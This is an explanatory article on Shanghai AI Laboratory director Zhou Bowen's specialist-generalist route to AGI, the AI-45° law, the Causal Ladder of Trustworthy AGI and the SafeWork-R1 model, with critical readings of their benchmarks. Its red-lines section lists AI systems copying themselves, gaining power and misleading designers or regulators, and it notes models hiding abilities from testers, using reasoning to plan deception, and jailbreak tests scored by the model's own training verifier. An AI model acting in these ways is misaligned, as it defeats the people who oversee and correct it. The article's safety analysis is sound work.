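# Zhou Bowen's specialist-generalist route to AGI and the AI-45° law at Shanghai AI Laboratory

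## The specialist-generalist route to AGI, proposed in July 2024

Specialist-generalist integration (通专融合) is a proposed route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can. Zhou Bowen (周伯文), director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented it on 4 July 2024 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Zhou wants developers to make a model expert in particular fields while preserving its general ability, instead of improving it at everything at once and waiting for expertise to follow. In another speech at the conference, he introduced the AI-45° law, the principle that safety should grow in step with capability (Xinmin Evening News, 2024).

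Zhou earned his doctorate at the University of Colorado and worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, becoming chief scientist of the Watson Group. He then ran the cloud and AI business of the e-commerce company JD.com for four years. According to his faculty page, Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, he founded the start-up Frontis.ai in December 2021 and became the laboratory's director on 1 April 2024, while holding a chair in electronic engineering at Tsinghua. His best-known research is on language. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on "self-attention", a way for a network to weigh the parts of a sentence against each other. According to his research group's biography, TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, the paper anticipated some ideas of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

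Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory at the 2020 WAIC (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The laboratory calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute", a Chinese category for research bodies outside the traditional academies and universities. MERICS, a German think tank on China, describes it as state-backed in *Profile Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development*. Details of its funding are scarce. LabIndex's *PJLab*, a web index entry with no named authors, gives its official name as Pujiang Laboratory (浦江实验室) and estimates its budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan a year ($700 million to $1.1 billion), heavily subsidised by a city AI fund. That figure is best treated as a rough guess. The laboratory's main products are the Intern models, which it releases openly: InternLM for language, InternVL for images and text, and the Intern-S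 series for science. The largest, Intern-S1-Pro, has a trillion parameters and came out in February 2026 (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026, *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model*).

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large amount of text, and so becomes able to answer questions, write and program. Scaling laws are the regular patterns in how its predictions improve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), text and computing power. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. Alignment is the effort to make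 a model follow human intentions and values, largely through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### The argument for two dimensions

Zhou sorts AI into narrow, broad and general. Zheng (2024), in *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*, a news report of the talk, traces the scheme to his thinking in 2015 and 2016. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) give a fuller version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, a perspective paper that appeared a week after the talk. Narrow AI learns from examples that people have labelled, and each new task needs a new model; they think work on it was largely complete by 2016. Broad AI, the stage of LLMs, learns from raw data by predicting what comes next, so one model can take on many tasks. General AI, which does not yet exist, would keep learning without human intervention.

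Zhou based his case on the history of the first two routes. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the best humans at their games but could do nothing else. After the Transformer arrived in 2017, models became general very quickly, but their expertise grew slowly while the energy, data and hardware they needed rose sharply. On a graph of expertise against generality, the specialised systems had moved along the expertise axis, while LLMs were moving along the generality axis. Zhou argued that most of the value lies in the region where both are high, and that developers should head for it directly. He called the entrance to that region the "value tipping point" (价值引爆点), where a model outperforms 90% of professionals and generalises as strongly as broad AI does. Such a model would also find serious users early, and feedback from its use would supply data for the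 next round of improvement.

Zhang, Qi and Zhou add an argument against each pure strategy. They argue that general models are less general than their scores suggest. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 88.7 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 89.7 for domain experts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates averaged 65. Yet such models still made common-sense mistakes that an unskilled person would avoid, and small changes to a task could cause errors.

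They argue against pure specialists because heavy fine-tuning towards the answers people want makes a model's output more uniform. A scientific tool needs to produce many different hypotheses if one of them is to be right, and broad general knowledge is meant to preserve that variety.

I̶t is worth noticing what the benchmark figures do to the main argument.

If a general model could already outscore people with doctorates on GPQA, then either expertise was not growing so slowly or GPQA measures it poorly. The three authors take the second view, but they offer no better measure and concede that existing tests have too few problems in each field to establish specialist ability. They also assert that, for the same resources, their route is cheaper and faster than scaling alone, but the paper has no experiment or cost estimate to support this.

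The route also had a strategic motive. Ouyang Wanli, who leads research on AI for science at the laboratory, told Gao, Yi and colleagues (2024) that a purely general route means competing for chips and other resources, which does not favour China. He said a good general model alongside specialised models for key fields would suit the country better. He added that a base model worth 80 points can reach 120 or even 200 in a specialised field after targeted work on data or algorithms. Ouyang was describing a team of models, whereas Zhou's talk mostly concerned a single model that is both general and specialised, and the July paper allows for either.

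Other Chinese computer scientists had similar worries but drew a different conclusion. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, an article in a Chinese computing journal, argues that general AI in data centres and specialised AI should be developed in parallel and need not merge, with "bounded intelligence" as the aim.

### What counts as a specialised generalist

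The milestone on Zhou's route is Specialized Generalist Intelligence (SGI), meaning AI that beats about 90% of human experts in at least one field and retains general abilities. Zhang, Qi and Zhou define it by extending a scale from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance and generality (narrow or general). Performance runs from Level 0 (no AI) through Emerging (at least equal to an unskilled human), Competent (50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (90th) and Virtuoso (99th, since renamed Exceptional) to Superhuman (better than everyone). A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at it, so the chatbots of 2023 counted as Emerging AGI even though they wrote short essays at the Competent level. Google researchers still build on the scale in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

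Zhang, Qi and Zhou add a third column, "Broad", between narrow and general, and place SGI in it at the Expert level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later proposed five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the original scale makes generality a binary property.

The stages run as follows.

| Stage | Specialised ability | General ability |
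|---|---|---|
| Emerging SGI | 90th percentile of skilled adults in one field | At least that of an unskilled human |
| Competent SGI | Competence in about 20% of typical tasks and fields | At least the median skilled adult across a broad range of tasks |
| Expert SGI | 90th percentile in about 90% of tasks | 50th to 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert AGI | 90th percentile or better across a wide range of non-physical tasks | The same |

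The paper gives the number of stages as three in the abstract, five at the start of the section that defines them, and four in the list itself. The simplest reading is three stages of SGI followed by Expert AGI as the goal. The 20% figure rests on the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a fifth of causes produce four fifths of effects. Zhang, Qi and Zhou infer that a fifth of skills would cover nearly 80% of everyday situations, but they offer no data on how skills map to situations.

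A model that diagnoses patients better than 92% of doctors but performs like an unskilled person at everything else is an Emerging SGI. A model at the 85th percentile of professionals in ten fields, such as law, accounting and programming, is not an SGI, because it doesn't reach the 90th percentile in any of them. It falls into the broad column of the extended table at the Competent level, which is labeled an "intermediate state" that struggles to produce high value, though many employers would prefer it to the diagnostic model. Raising it to the 89th percentile in all ten fields would not change this classification, but raising it to the 90th in just one would make it an SGI.

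A model therefore qualifies as SGI if it is expert in one field and meets a low minimum in the rest. According to the paper, ordinary chatbots already met that minimum in 2024, so expertise in one field was the only real requirement left. This fits poorly with the talk, where Zhou placed the high value in models that also generalise strongly. The diagnostician has the expertise but hardly any of the generality. Only the later stages, which raise both, match the region Zhou had in mind.

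How broadly a "field" is defined and whom the system is compared with also matter a great deal in practice. A model may pass if the field is reading chest X-rays but fail if it is medicine. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, which for English writing means anyone literate and fluent. Zhang, Qi and Zhou treat "skilled adults" and "human experts" as the same people. This makes little difference for diagnosis, since the adults who can do it are mostly doctors, but beating 90% of literate adults at writing is far easier than beating 90% of professional writers.

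### Three capabilities and a framework of two systems

Besides the thresholds, Zhang, Qi and Zhou expect an SGI to have three capabilities. It should keep learning new tasks across fields, discover new knowledge and problems by itself while judging its own progress, and set its goals in line with human values. They expect these capabilities to strengthen one another as a system moves up the stages. None of them is part of the percentile test, however, so a model that stopped learning after training could still qualify.

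Their plan for building such a system borrows the distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised between System 1 (fast, intuitive thinking) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking). The plan has three layers, with four components in total.

The bottom layer strengthens each system separately. The authors consider scaling up search the most promising method for System 2. The model generates many possible next steps or whole answers, scores them, and pursues the best. Such search was central to AlphaGo's success. It works most readily in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and the authors acknowledge that its use in open-ended writing was largely unexplored. System 1 then learns from System 2's results, much as a human expert who has reasoned through a type of problem many times begins to see the answer at a glance. This is done by training a smaller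 or faster model on the best answers of a slower one.

The middle layer coordinates the two systems. A simple version sends easy questions to a fast, lightweight model and passes hard ones to a slower model when the first has low confidence in its answer. Finer versions switch between models step by step, or even word by word, within one answer. Either "system" may consist of many models. Deciding when to switch is much of the difficulty. Most existing methods coordinate models through their outputs because nobody understands the inner workings of LLMs well.

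In the top layer, the two systems improve by taking on new tasks and interacting with the world. Neural networks tend to lose earlier knowledge when they learn something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Updating one system can also leave it mismatched with the other. The authors suggest keeping one system stable while the other changes, and storing knowledge in separate modules.

According to Zheng's report of the WAIC talk, Zhou placed the laboratory's InternLM and InternVL projects in the bottom layer and Taoyuan (桃源), a simulated training ground for robots, in the top one. These were existing projects that fitted the scheme, and they do not test whether the layers work better together than apart. The July paper reports no experiment on that either, but it identifies a missing piece, a "data mixture law" that would predict how much general and how much specialised data to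 train on, as scaling laws predict the gains from increasing size.

The authors argue that a specialised generalist is easier to control than a pure generalist because it has clearer boundaries. That may hold for the diagnostician, but it is harder to believe at Expert SGI, when the system handles 90% of tasks.

### Biomedical models as first evidence

Zhang, Qi and Zhou take their examples of Emerging SGI from medicine. Their table lists Medprompt, a method for prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 on medical questions, and Med-Gemini, Google's medical version of its Gemini model. In the accompanying text, they say more cautiously that such systems are close to this stage and that their expertise needs fuller evaluation. Medprompt is an awkward example for their argument because it gets expert-level scores from a general model by prompting alone.

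Zhou's own group at Tsinghua had published a more direct attempt a month earlier. In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) set out to build "specialized generalists" in biomedicine from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model. They assembled about 410,000 medical instructions, some existing and some synthetic, from exam questions, research literature and open-ended queries. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the team checked its multiple-choice answers against the correct ones. For about 100,000 of the instructions, they collected answers from eight models and had GPT-4 rank them. The dataset cost around $20,000.

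The team first fine-tuned Llama 3 on the medical instructions. One variant also used 190,000 general instructions to protect the model's other abilities. The team then applied preference learning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same question to shift the model towards the better ones. They also trained a reward model to score answers and used it for a further round of preference learning on the 8-billion-parameter model's own output.

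The table below compares the results with those of Meta's chat versions of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, another medical model built on Llama 3. The medical average covers nine tests and uses the most common answer from repeated attempts. GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic problems.

| Model | Medical average | MMLU | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 71.5 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 34.2 |
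| UltraMedical 8B | 78.3 | 68.1 | 75.9 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 83.7 | 82.0 | 93.0 | 39.5 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 85.9 | 60.1 | 90.5 | 29.2 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 86.5 | 77.2 | 88.7 | 39.7 |

The small model gained almost seven points in medicine and lost little apart from some arithmetic. The large one gained under three points and lost more than four on both MMLU and GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and call for more work on how to mix the data. Part of the gap may reflect Meta's own fine-tuning, because the UltraMedical models start from the versions of Llama 3 without it. The comparison with OpenBioLLM is more favorable to Zhou's idea, because UltraMedical kept far more of its general knowledge at about the same medical score.

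The evidence is weak for the stronger claim that general training makes a model a better specialist. Adding the general instructions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's medical average after fine-tuning from 75.2 to 75.9. It lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's average from 84.6 to 84.3, and after preference learning the difference was at most half a point. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the results underscore "the necessity for specialized generalists".

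The headline score in the paper's text, 86.5 for the 70-billion-parameter model on MedQA, a test of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, is also incorrect. The results table lists 85.4 for MedQA, and 86.5 is the average over all nine medical tests. At 85.4, the model is still about level with GPT-4 under plain prompting (85.8) and behind GPT-4 with Medprompt (90.2).

These scores are percentages of correct answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions. The team did not have physicians sit the same tests, so the scores don't show how the models compare with doctors. It is therefore unknown whether UltraMedical reached the 90th percentile in even one field, the condition for the first stage of SGI.

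## The AI-45° law and the causal ladder, July to December 2024

Zhou introduced the AI-45° law in his other speech of 4 July 2024, to the conference's plenary session. *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (Gao, Ye et al., 2024), a newspaper report from the conference, describes the speech in detail. Zhou began with people's fears about AI: leaked data, forgery and disinformation, bias, lost jobs and, at the extreme, machines that escape human control. He said most of these were still potential risks, though the first signs had appeared.

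Zhou argued that the worry stems from AI developing out of balance. He showed a graph with technical capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Capability was rising exponentially, while safety work was fragmented and came after the fact. Developers attacked a finished model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), labelled its output or surrounded it with filters (guardrails). Zhou blamed a gap in investment, with safety having fewer talented people, less commercial incentive and less computing power. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes his estimate that only 1 percent of investment went to safety. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he repeated the complaint that year in the official magazine of China's internet regulator, writing that companies build models first and add guardrails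 later.

As a remedy, he proposed the AI-45° law, which holds that AI should develop roughly along the 45° line on this graph over the long run. Short-term fluctuations are acceptable, but development should not stay below or above the line for long. At a forum the next day, Wang Yingchun of the laboratory's governance research centre explained the idea as capabilities and safety measures advancing at a ratio of about 1:1, according to Concordia AI (2024), the safety organisation that hosted the forum.

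In December, the laboratory turned the speech into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), with Zhou as the last of four authors. The paper uses the term "crippled AI" for AI whose capability has outpaced its safety. Zhou had used a similar image in July, when he called AI's development lame (跛脚).

Despite its name, the AI-45° law is a norm that prescribes how models should improve, unlike scaling laws, which describe how they do improve. Zhou's own graph would contradict the law if it were meant as a description.

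### "Safety first" and the upper limit

Zhou said he wanted a technical approach that puts safety first while letting performance grow over the long term. An upper limit on safety fits awkwardly with that aim, but he justified it by saying that straying from the line for long would hold back development and industrial use. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper that Zhou co-wrote, treats the two sides separately: staying below the line raises the risk of catastrophe, while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation".

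As long as capability is ahead, both demands require safety to grow faster. They differ once safety catches up. Nobody would object to a model that became safer without any drawbacks, so the harm of being above the line must come from the drawbacks of safety measures, such as refusals of harmless requests, delayed releases or chips diverted from other work. The upper limit therefore makes most sense as a limit on the drawbacks developers should accept, but the graph doesn't show them. Such a limit is reasonable for a chatbot that is occasionally rude, but much harder to defend for a system that might help someone build a biological weapon.

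The two-sided rule fits Chinese policy. Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* describes the country's approach as "two hands, both strong", meaning advancing development while safeguarding security.

### What the angle measures

A more basic difficulty is that the axes have no units. Suppose a model scores 50 out of 100 on both a capability test and a safety test, and its successor scores 60 on both. The successor sits ten points to the right and ten points up on the graph, at an angle of arctan(10/10) = 45°. If the same two models score 20 and 24 on a harder safety test, the angle becomes arctan(4/10), or about 22°, although neither model has changed. Developers and critics can therefore choose an easier or harder safety test to get the angle they want.

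Exponential growth adds to the problem because many safety scores are percentages, which stop at 100. If three successive models refuse 90%, 99% and 99.9% of dangerous requests, the score rises by nine points and then by 0.9, so its curve flattens. But failures fall tenfold each time, so plotting the failure rate on a logarithmic scale would show the same progress as a straight line.

It is also unclear whether the law concerns a model's position or its direction. Wang's 1:1 ratio describes direction. Suppose a model scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, then gains ten points on each. It has moved at 45° but is still 40 points short on safety. It would have to climb more steeply than 45° to reach the line, which a limit on direction would forbid. Zhou presumably means position, since he wants the gap to close.

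An earlier attempt to define the balance, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), proposed that researchers should improve a "safety-capabilities ratio", meaning that they should raise safety by more than it would have risen by default. A method that lifts a model from 50 to 60 on both safety and capability satisfies Wang's version but leaves that ratio at 1. The paper also warns that a better score on a safety metric does not necessarily mean more safety overall.

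Sun and colleagues plotted real models on the graph, using scores from an outside benchmark site. They conclude that safety lags far behind capability, because leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, scored much higher on capability than on safety. They may well be right, but the plot can't show it, because the two scores come from different tests and part of the gap may only reflect how hard each test is.

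The 45° angle can be read loosely, as an image of balance. Yang and colleagues allow for flexibility in applying the law, and Zhou himself qualified it with "roughly" and "in the long term". On this reading, the switch from 45° to 22° does not refute the law. But without a stated tolerance or time limit, it is impossible to show that any developer has broken it.

Researchers can test a weaker version of the law by choosing capability and safety tests in advance and checking whether a training method raises one score while lowering the other. This does not require a common scale for capability and safety. An experiment can establish little more than this, although *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory's report on a model trained with the law in mind, describes its method as a way "to achieve the AI-45° Law".

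Spending targets would be easier to check than the 45° angle because an auditor can count money, though spending is a crude measure of safety. At the forum on 5 July, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, suggested that 10% of AI research and development spending should go to safety, and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported a share of one third.

### Red lines and yellow lines

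Yang and colleagues add thresholds to the law. A red line is an intolerable level of risk. They take five of these from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, who agreed on them in Beijing in March 2024:

- An AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- It should not unduly increase its own power and influence.
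- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.
- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

Zhou spoke at a later meeting in the series, in Venice in September 2024, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025).

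The red lines partly answer the objection to an upper limit on safety. A model that copies itself without approval has crossed a red line wherever it stands on the graph, so better performance cannot justify the most serious dangers. The rule on deception also protects the measurements, because a model that hides its abilities from testers will look less dangerous than it is.

A yellow line is an early warning before a red line. Sun and colleagues say it marks the point where capability begins to outpace safety. Yang and colleagues present yellow lines as a complement to existing frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards once its models reach specified capability thresholds. An inspector can check whether the safeguard for a given threshold is in place without measuring capability and safety on the same scale. Yellow lines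 could make the law workable in the same way if each came with a named test and a required response.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Substack essay, notes that the evaluation group METR published a similar graph shortly before Zhou's speech and suggests that it may have influenced him. METR's horizontal axis shows dangerous capabilities, and its vertical axis shows protective measures. Dangerous capabilities are a narrower and more useful measure than capability in general, because a model that gets better at translating poetry hardly needs new protection. On Zhou's graph, that model would move to the right and need more safety to stay on the line.

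### The Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI

Zhou said in July that many technical paths might lead to the 45° line. The laboratory was exploring one centred on causality, which he named the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI in tribute to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder sorts safety techniques into three layers. The table gives examples from the December version, as Logogram describes it.

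| Layer | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Make the model's behaviour broadly match human values | Supervised fine-tuning; machine unlearning (removing unwanted knowledge or behaviour) |
| Intervenable | Let people examine the system and change what it does | Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback; mechanistic interpretability (tracing the computations inside a network) |
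| Reflectable | Have the system examine its own conduct and its effects | Value reflection; world models; counterfactual interpretability |

In value reflection, a model keeps reviewing its actions and refining its understanding of what people value. A world model is an internal representation of the environment that lets a system predict the results of an action before taking it. Counterfactual interpretability explains an output by identifying what change to the input would have altered it.

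Yang and colleagues also distinguish endogenous trustworthiness, which comes from the model itself, from exogenous trustworthiness, which comes from outside safeguards. For example, a model may have learned not to explain how to make a poison, or a filter may block the explanation before it reaches the user. The distinction matters for a laboratory that releases its models openly, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter.

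In his speech, Zhou placed the field mostly at approximate alignment, with some attempts at intervention. The December paper was more optimistic. In September, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to Logogram, Yang and colleagues thought that line of models at least partly reached the reflectable layer. Such a model can consider the effects of its answer, but it can also use the extra reasoning to solve harder problems, including harmful ones, so longer reasoning is weak evidence of the kind of reflection the ladder requires.

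Yang and colleagues also define five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A system must first be reliable in how it takes in information, and eventually in how it acts alone and works with others. They expect safety to depend more on the intervenable and reflectable layers as systems advance through the levels. Because the levels are based on what a system does, they show where it needs to be trustworthy more than how trustworthy it is.

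The paper ends with a brief set of governance measures. Zhou's speech had called for strong technology, improvement throughout the development process, the involvement of many parties and "agile governance". None of these proposals specifies who would measure a model's distance from the line, or what should happen to a developer that stays below it.

Logogram's criticism is the most detailed and concerns the ladder more than the graph. The essay questions why unlearning counts as approximate alignment while reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as intervenable, since unlearning often works by fine-tuning a model away from bad behaviour and so is not fundamentally different. It also objects that the ladder presents counterfactual interpretability, which usually refers to methods for explaining older kinds of machine learning, as an advanced form of mechanistic interpretability.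 Some entries, such as mechanistic interpretability and "scalable oversight" (supervising systems too capable for people to check directly), are research goals and not finished tools. Overall, Logogram concludes that the framework "essentially just gestures at some areas of research that could help".

The laboratory's own papers support the complaint about sorting. In July 2024, Zhou put techniques for aligning models with human preferences under approximate alignment. Five months later, learning from feedback was in the intervenable layer. In September 2025, Sun and colleagues, who extend the ladder to five levels by dividing reflection into three, moved it back to the bottom. The best-known alignment technique thus moved up a layer and back down within fourteen months, though the technique itself changed little. A developer therefore can't use the classification to show progress, though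 it can still help organise a survey of research.

### Pearl's rungs and the laboratory's layers

Pearl's ladder of causation sorts questions into three rungs. The lowest is association, written P(Y | X), which is how likely Y is given that someone observes X. The middle rung is intervention, written P(Y | do(X)), which is how likely Y is if someone makes X happen. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down does not cause rain. The top rung is counterfactuals, which concern what Y would have been in a particular case if X had been different. The order matters because data from a lower rung are generally not enough to answer questions on a higher one.

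The match is good in places. Supervised fine-tuning is association, because it teaches a model which answers go with which prompts. Some work in mechanistic interpretability is intervention in Pearl's strict sense, because researchers change a value inside the network, hold the rest fixed and watch how the output changes. A system that works out what would have happened had it acted otherwise is reasoning counterfactually.

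Elsewhere, only the names match those of the causal ladder. Sun and colleagues define their intervention level as monitoring a system's outputs and stopping the system when it crosses a threshold. An operator who does this intervenes in the everyday sense, but need not learn anything about causes. Reinforcement learning from feedback changes a model's parameters, but so does the fine-tuning one layer below. Value reflection may involve counterfactuals, but a model can also check a draft answer against a list of principles without using counterfactuals.

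The layers are also less strictly ordered than the rungs of Pearl's ladder, where each higher rung requires information that the lower ones lack. A developer can train a model to reflect on its answers even if nobody can trace its inner workings. If Yang and colleagues place o1-preview correctly, it is an example. A higher rung doesn't guarantee more safety either, since a system that reasons well about counterfactuals can use that skill to plan a deception. The causal vocabulary is still useful for prompting research.

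### How the law connects to the specialist-generalist route

The two ideas appear together a week after the speeches, in Zhang, Qi and Zhou's paper on Specialized Generalist Intelligence (SGI). One of the three capabilities it lists, "value-aligned optimization", bears on safety, but the benefits it names are mostly practical, such as serving people's real needs better. In a short passage on risk near the end, Zhang and colleagues mention harmful content and invented facts, and call for highly controllable output in uses such as surgery and financial analysis. They then recommend developing performance and safety together, and add in one sentence that this approach follows an AI-45° law.

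This link is weak. No stage of SGI has a safety threshold, so a model could pass them all while falling further below the 45° line. Apart from claiming that specialised generalists have clearer boundaries, the paper doesn't explain how combining expert skill with general ability would make a system safer.

The two graphs are hard to combine. Zhou's case for specialised generalists depends on splitting capability into expertise and generality, but the AI-45° law puts capability on a single axis. If that axis measures average ability, a model that becomes expert in virology and improves at nothing else would barely move along it, yet its potential for harm could rise sharply. At the forum on 5 July, Shao Jing, who leads the laboratory's work on the safety of large models, predicted that risks would intensify in specific domains, such as scientific disciplines. Those are also the fields where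 a specialised generalist is supposed to be most valuable. To apply the law to such a model, developers would need to compare capability and safety separately in each field where it becomes an expert.

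## Safety research under the AI-45° law, 2025 to 2026

The laboratory's most direct attempt to put the AI-45° law into practice is SafeWork-R1, a model from July 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers and accepts images as well as text. The laboratory built it by further training Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B with SafeLadder, a staged method for raising safety and capability together. *SafeWork-R1*, the laboratory's report on the model, uses "safety" broadly, to include moral values and trustworthiness.

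### SafeLadder's three verifiers

Most of SafeLadder is reinforcement learning, so the outcome depends heavily on how answers are scored. A simple rule can check arithmetic but can't tell whether advice is dangerous, so the laboratory built three verifiers, which are models that score another model's answers during training.

The safety verifier is a small Qwen model trained to label answers as human annotators did. The team had Google's Gemini 2.0 and the laboratory's own InternVL2.5 answer risky questions, and annotators sorted the answers into six classes, including "unsafe", "safe with warning" and "unnecessary refusal". The training data included about 45,000 samples with images, plus 20,000 harmless queries to keep the verifier from favouring needless refusals. On the laboratory's own test set, it judged 85.7% of answers correctly, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On SIUO,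 an outside test in which a text and an image are each harmless alone but dangerous together, it scored 88.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 98.2% without special training.

For the value verifier, scholars from the humanities and social sciences classified situations in which values matter. GPT-4o wrote conflicts to fit these categories, and models and human reviewers filtered 140,000 candidate samples down to 80,000. The verifier labels each answer "good" or "bad". A good answer to a malicious request must also steer the conversation in a constructive direction.

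The knowledge verifier penalises lucky guesses. The team collected about 120,000 questions in ten disciplines and kept those that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered inconsistently. Three other models then answered them, and the team labelled each answer as correct or incorrect and as certain or uncertain, judging certainty by whether a model kept giving the same answer. Only answers that were both correct and certain counted as good examples.

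### The four training stages

SafeLadder starts with fine-tuning on long worked solutions, which the team took largely from stronger models and filtered for correctness.

Reinforcement learning follows in two steps, first on general ability alone, then on safety, values and general ability together. The laboratory chose this order because models tend to lose safety behaviour when they train further on difficult tasks. The reason is sensible, but it implies that every later round of capability training would need another round of safety training after it.

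The third stage shortens the model's reasoning, because reasoning models often write out sensitive material before giving a harmless answer. For each general question, the method splits the model's sampled answers into a longer and a shorter half. A long answer with reward R loses αR/2, and every short answer gains α/2 times the average reward of the long ones, with α set at 0.05. If all the answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each short answer ends up with 0.05 more than each long one. If the long answers all earn 0, no rewards change. The laboratory applied this formula only to general questions, but it reports that safety and value scores also rose.

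In the last stage, the model learns to search the web and state how confident it is. Training maximises R + λ(U − 0.9), where R rewards accuracy and U measures how well the model's confidence matches its correctness. Whenever U falls below 0.9, λ grows and U counts for more. On four search benchmarks, the share of answers that were wrong but stated with certainty fell from 43% to 8%, and accuracy rose from 26% to 43%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but it was confidently wrong 46% of the time. The drop in confident errors may be the most valuable result in the report for users who have to decide which answers to trust.

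### Results against the base model

The laboratory reports average improvements of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. The table gives the individual scores, with the three parts of M³oralBench averaged. The laboratory lists no separate scores for the seventh general benchmark, MM-IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions about images.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
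|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests with images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Requests whose safety depends on the situation shown | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| XSTest-Safe | Answering harmless questions | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| SIUO | Harmless text and image, dangerous together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| FLAMES | Chinese prompts that attack a model's values | 39.1 | 65.3 |
| M³oralBench | Moral judgement with images | 60.7 | 64.5 |
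| MMMU | Expert-level knowledge | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| OlympiadBench | Competition problems | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| GAOKAO-MM | Chinese university entrance exam | 73.1 | 78.2 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The headline figures must be relative gains. In percentage points, the average rise was 25.8 on the four safety benchmarks and 7.7 on the five tests of knowledge and reasoning. The laboratory doesn't explain its calculation, but averaging the relative gains on the six safety and value benchmarks gives about 48%, close to its 46.54%. That average drops to about 30% without SIUO, which had a gain of 137%.

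The IFEval score fell by 11.4 points, as the failure rate on explicit instructions rose from 13.7% to 25.1%. The laboratory describes this as "no significant drop", but the loss matters for safety as well as usefulness, because people control a model largely by instructing it.

The model answered 99.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest-Safe, up from 91.2%, so more frequent refusals cannot explain its safety gains.

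The red-teaming results are harder to trust because the laboratory's own safety verifier scored the responses. The verifier had also supplied rewards during training, so the model had been trained to get high scores from it. By the verifier's scoring, the share of harmless responses to single-message jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) rose from 79.4% to 95.4%, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For attacks spread over several messages, the share rose from 60.6% to 90.2%, well ahead of Claude's 81.0%. When the team read some of the conversations, it found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful.

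The laboratory also recruited 243 people to talk to SafeWork-R1 and four other models in random order, and kept 237 valid samples. It reports that SafeWork-R1 was broadly comparable to the leading models, was better at identifying risks, replied within a second, and never used deceptive strategies. Response time depends partly on the servers. The participants chose their topics from SIUO and M³oralBench, so the study is not fully independent of the benchmark scores.

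### What the plotted diagonal shows

The laboratory plots versions of SafeWork-R1 saved during training, with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Both scores rise, which the laboratory counts as fulfilling the law. The average gains in points give a path of about 73° (arctan(25.8/7.7)), steeper than 45°, though other benchmarks would give a different angle.

The laboratory had some influence over the tests. Contributors to SafeWork-R1 also co-wrote MM-SafetyBench and FLAMES, and the team matched the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data to those in the evaluation benchmarks. Other researchers can rerun the public benchmarks, but high scores on them are weaker evidence about risks the team did not consider.

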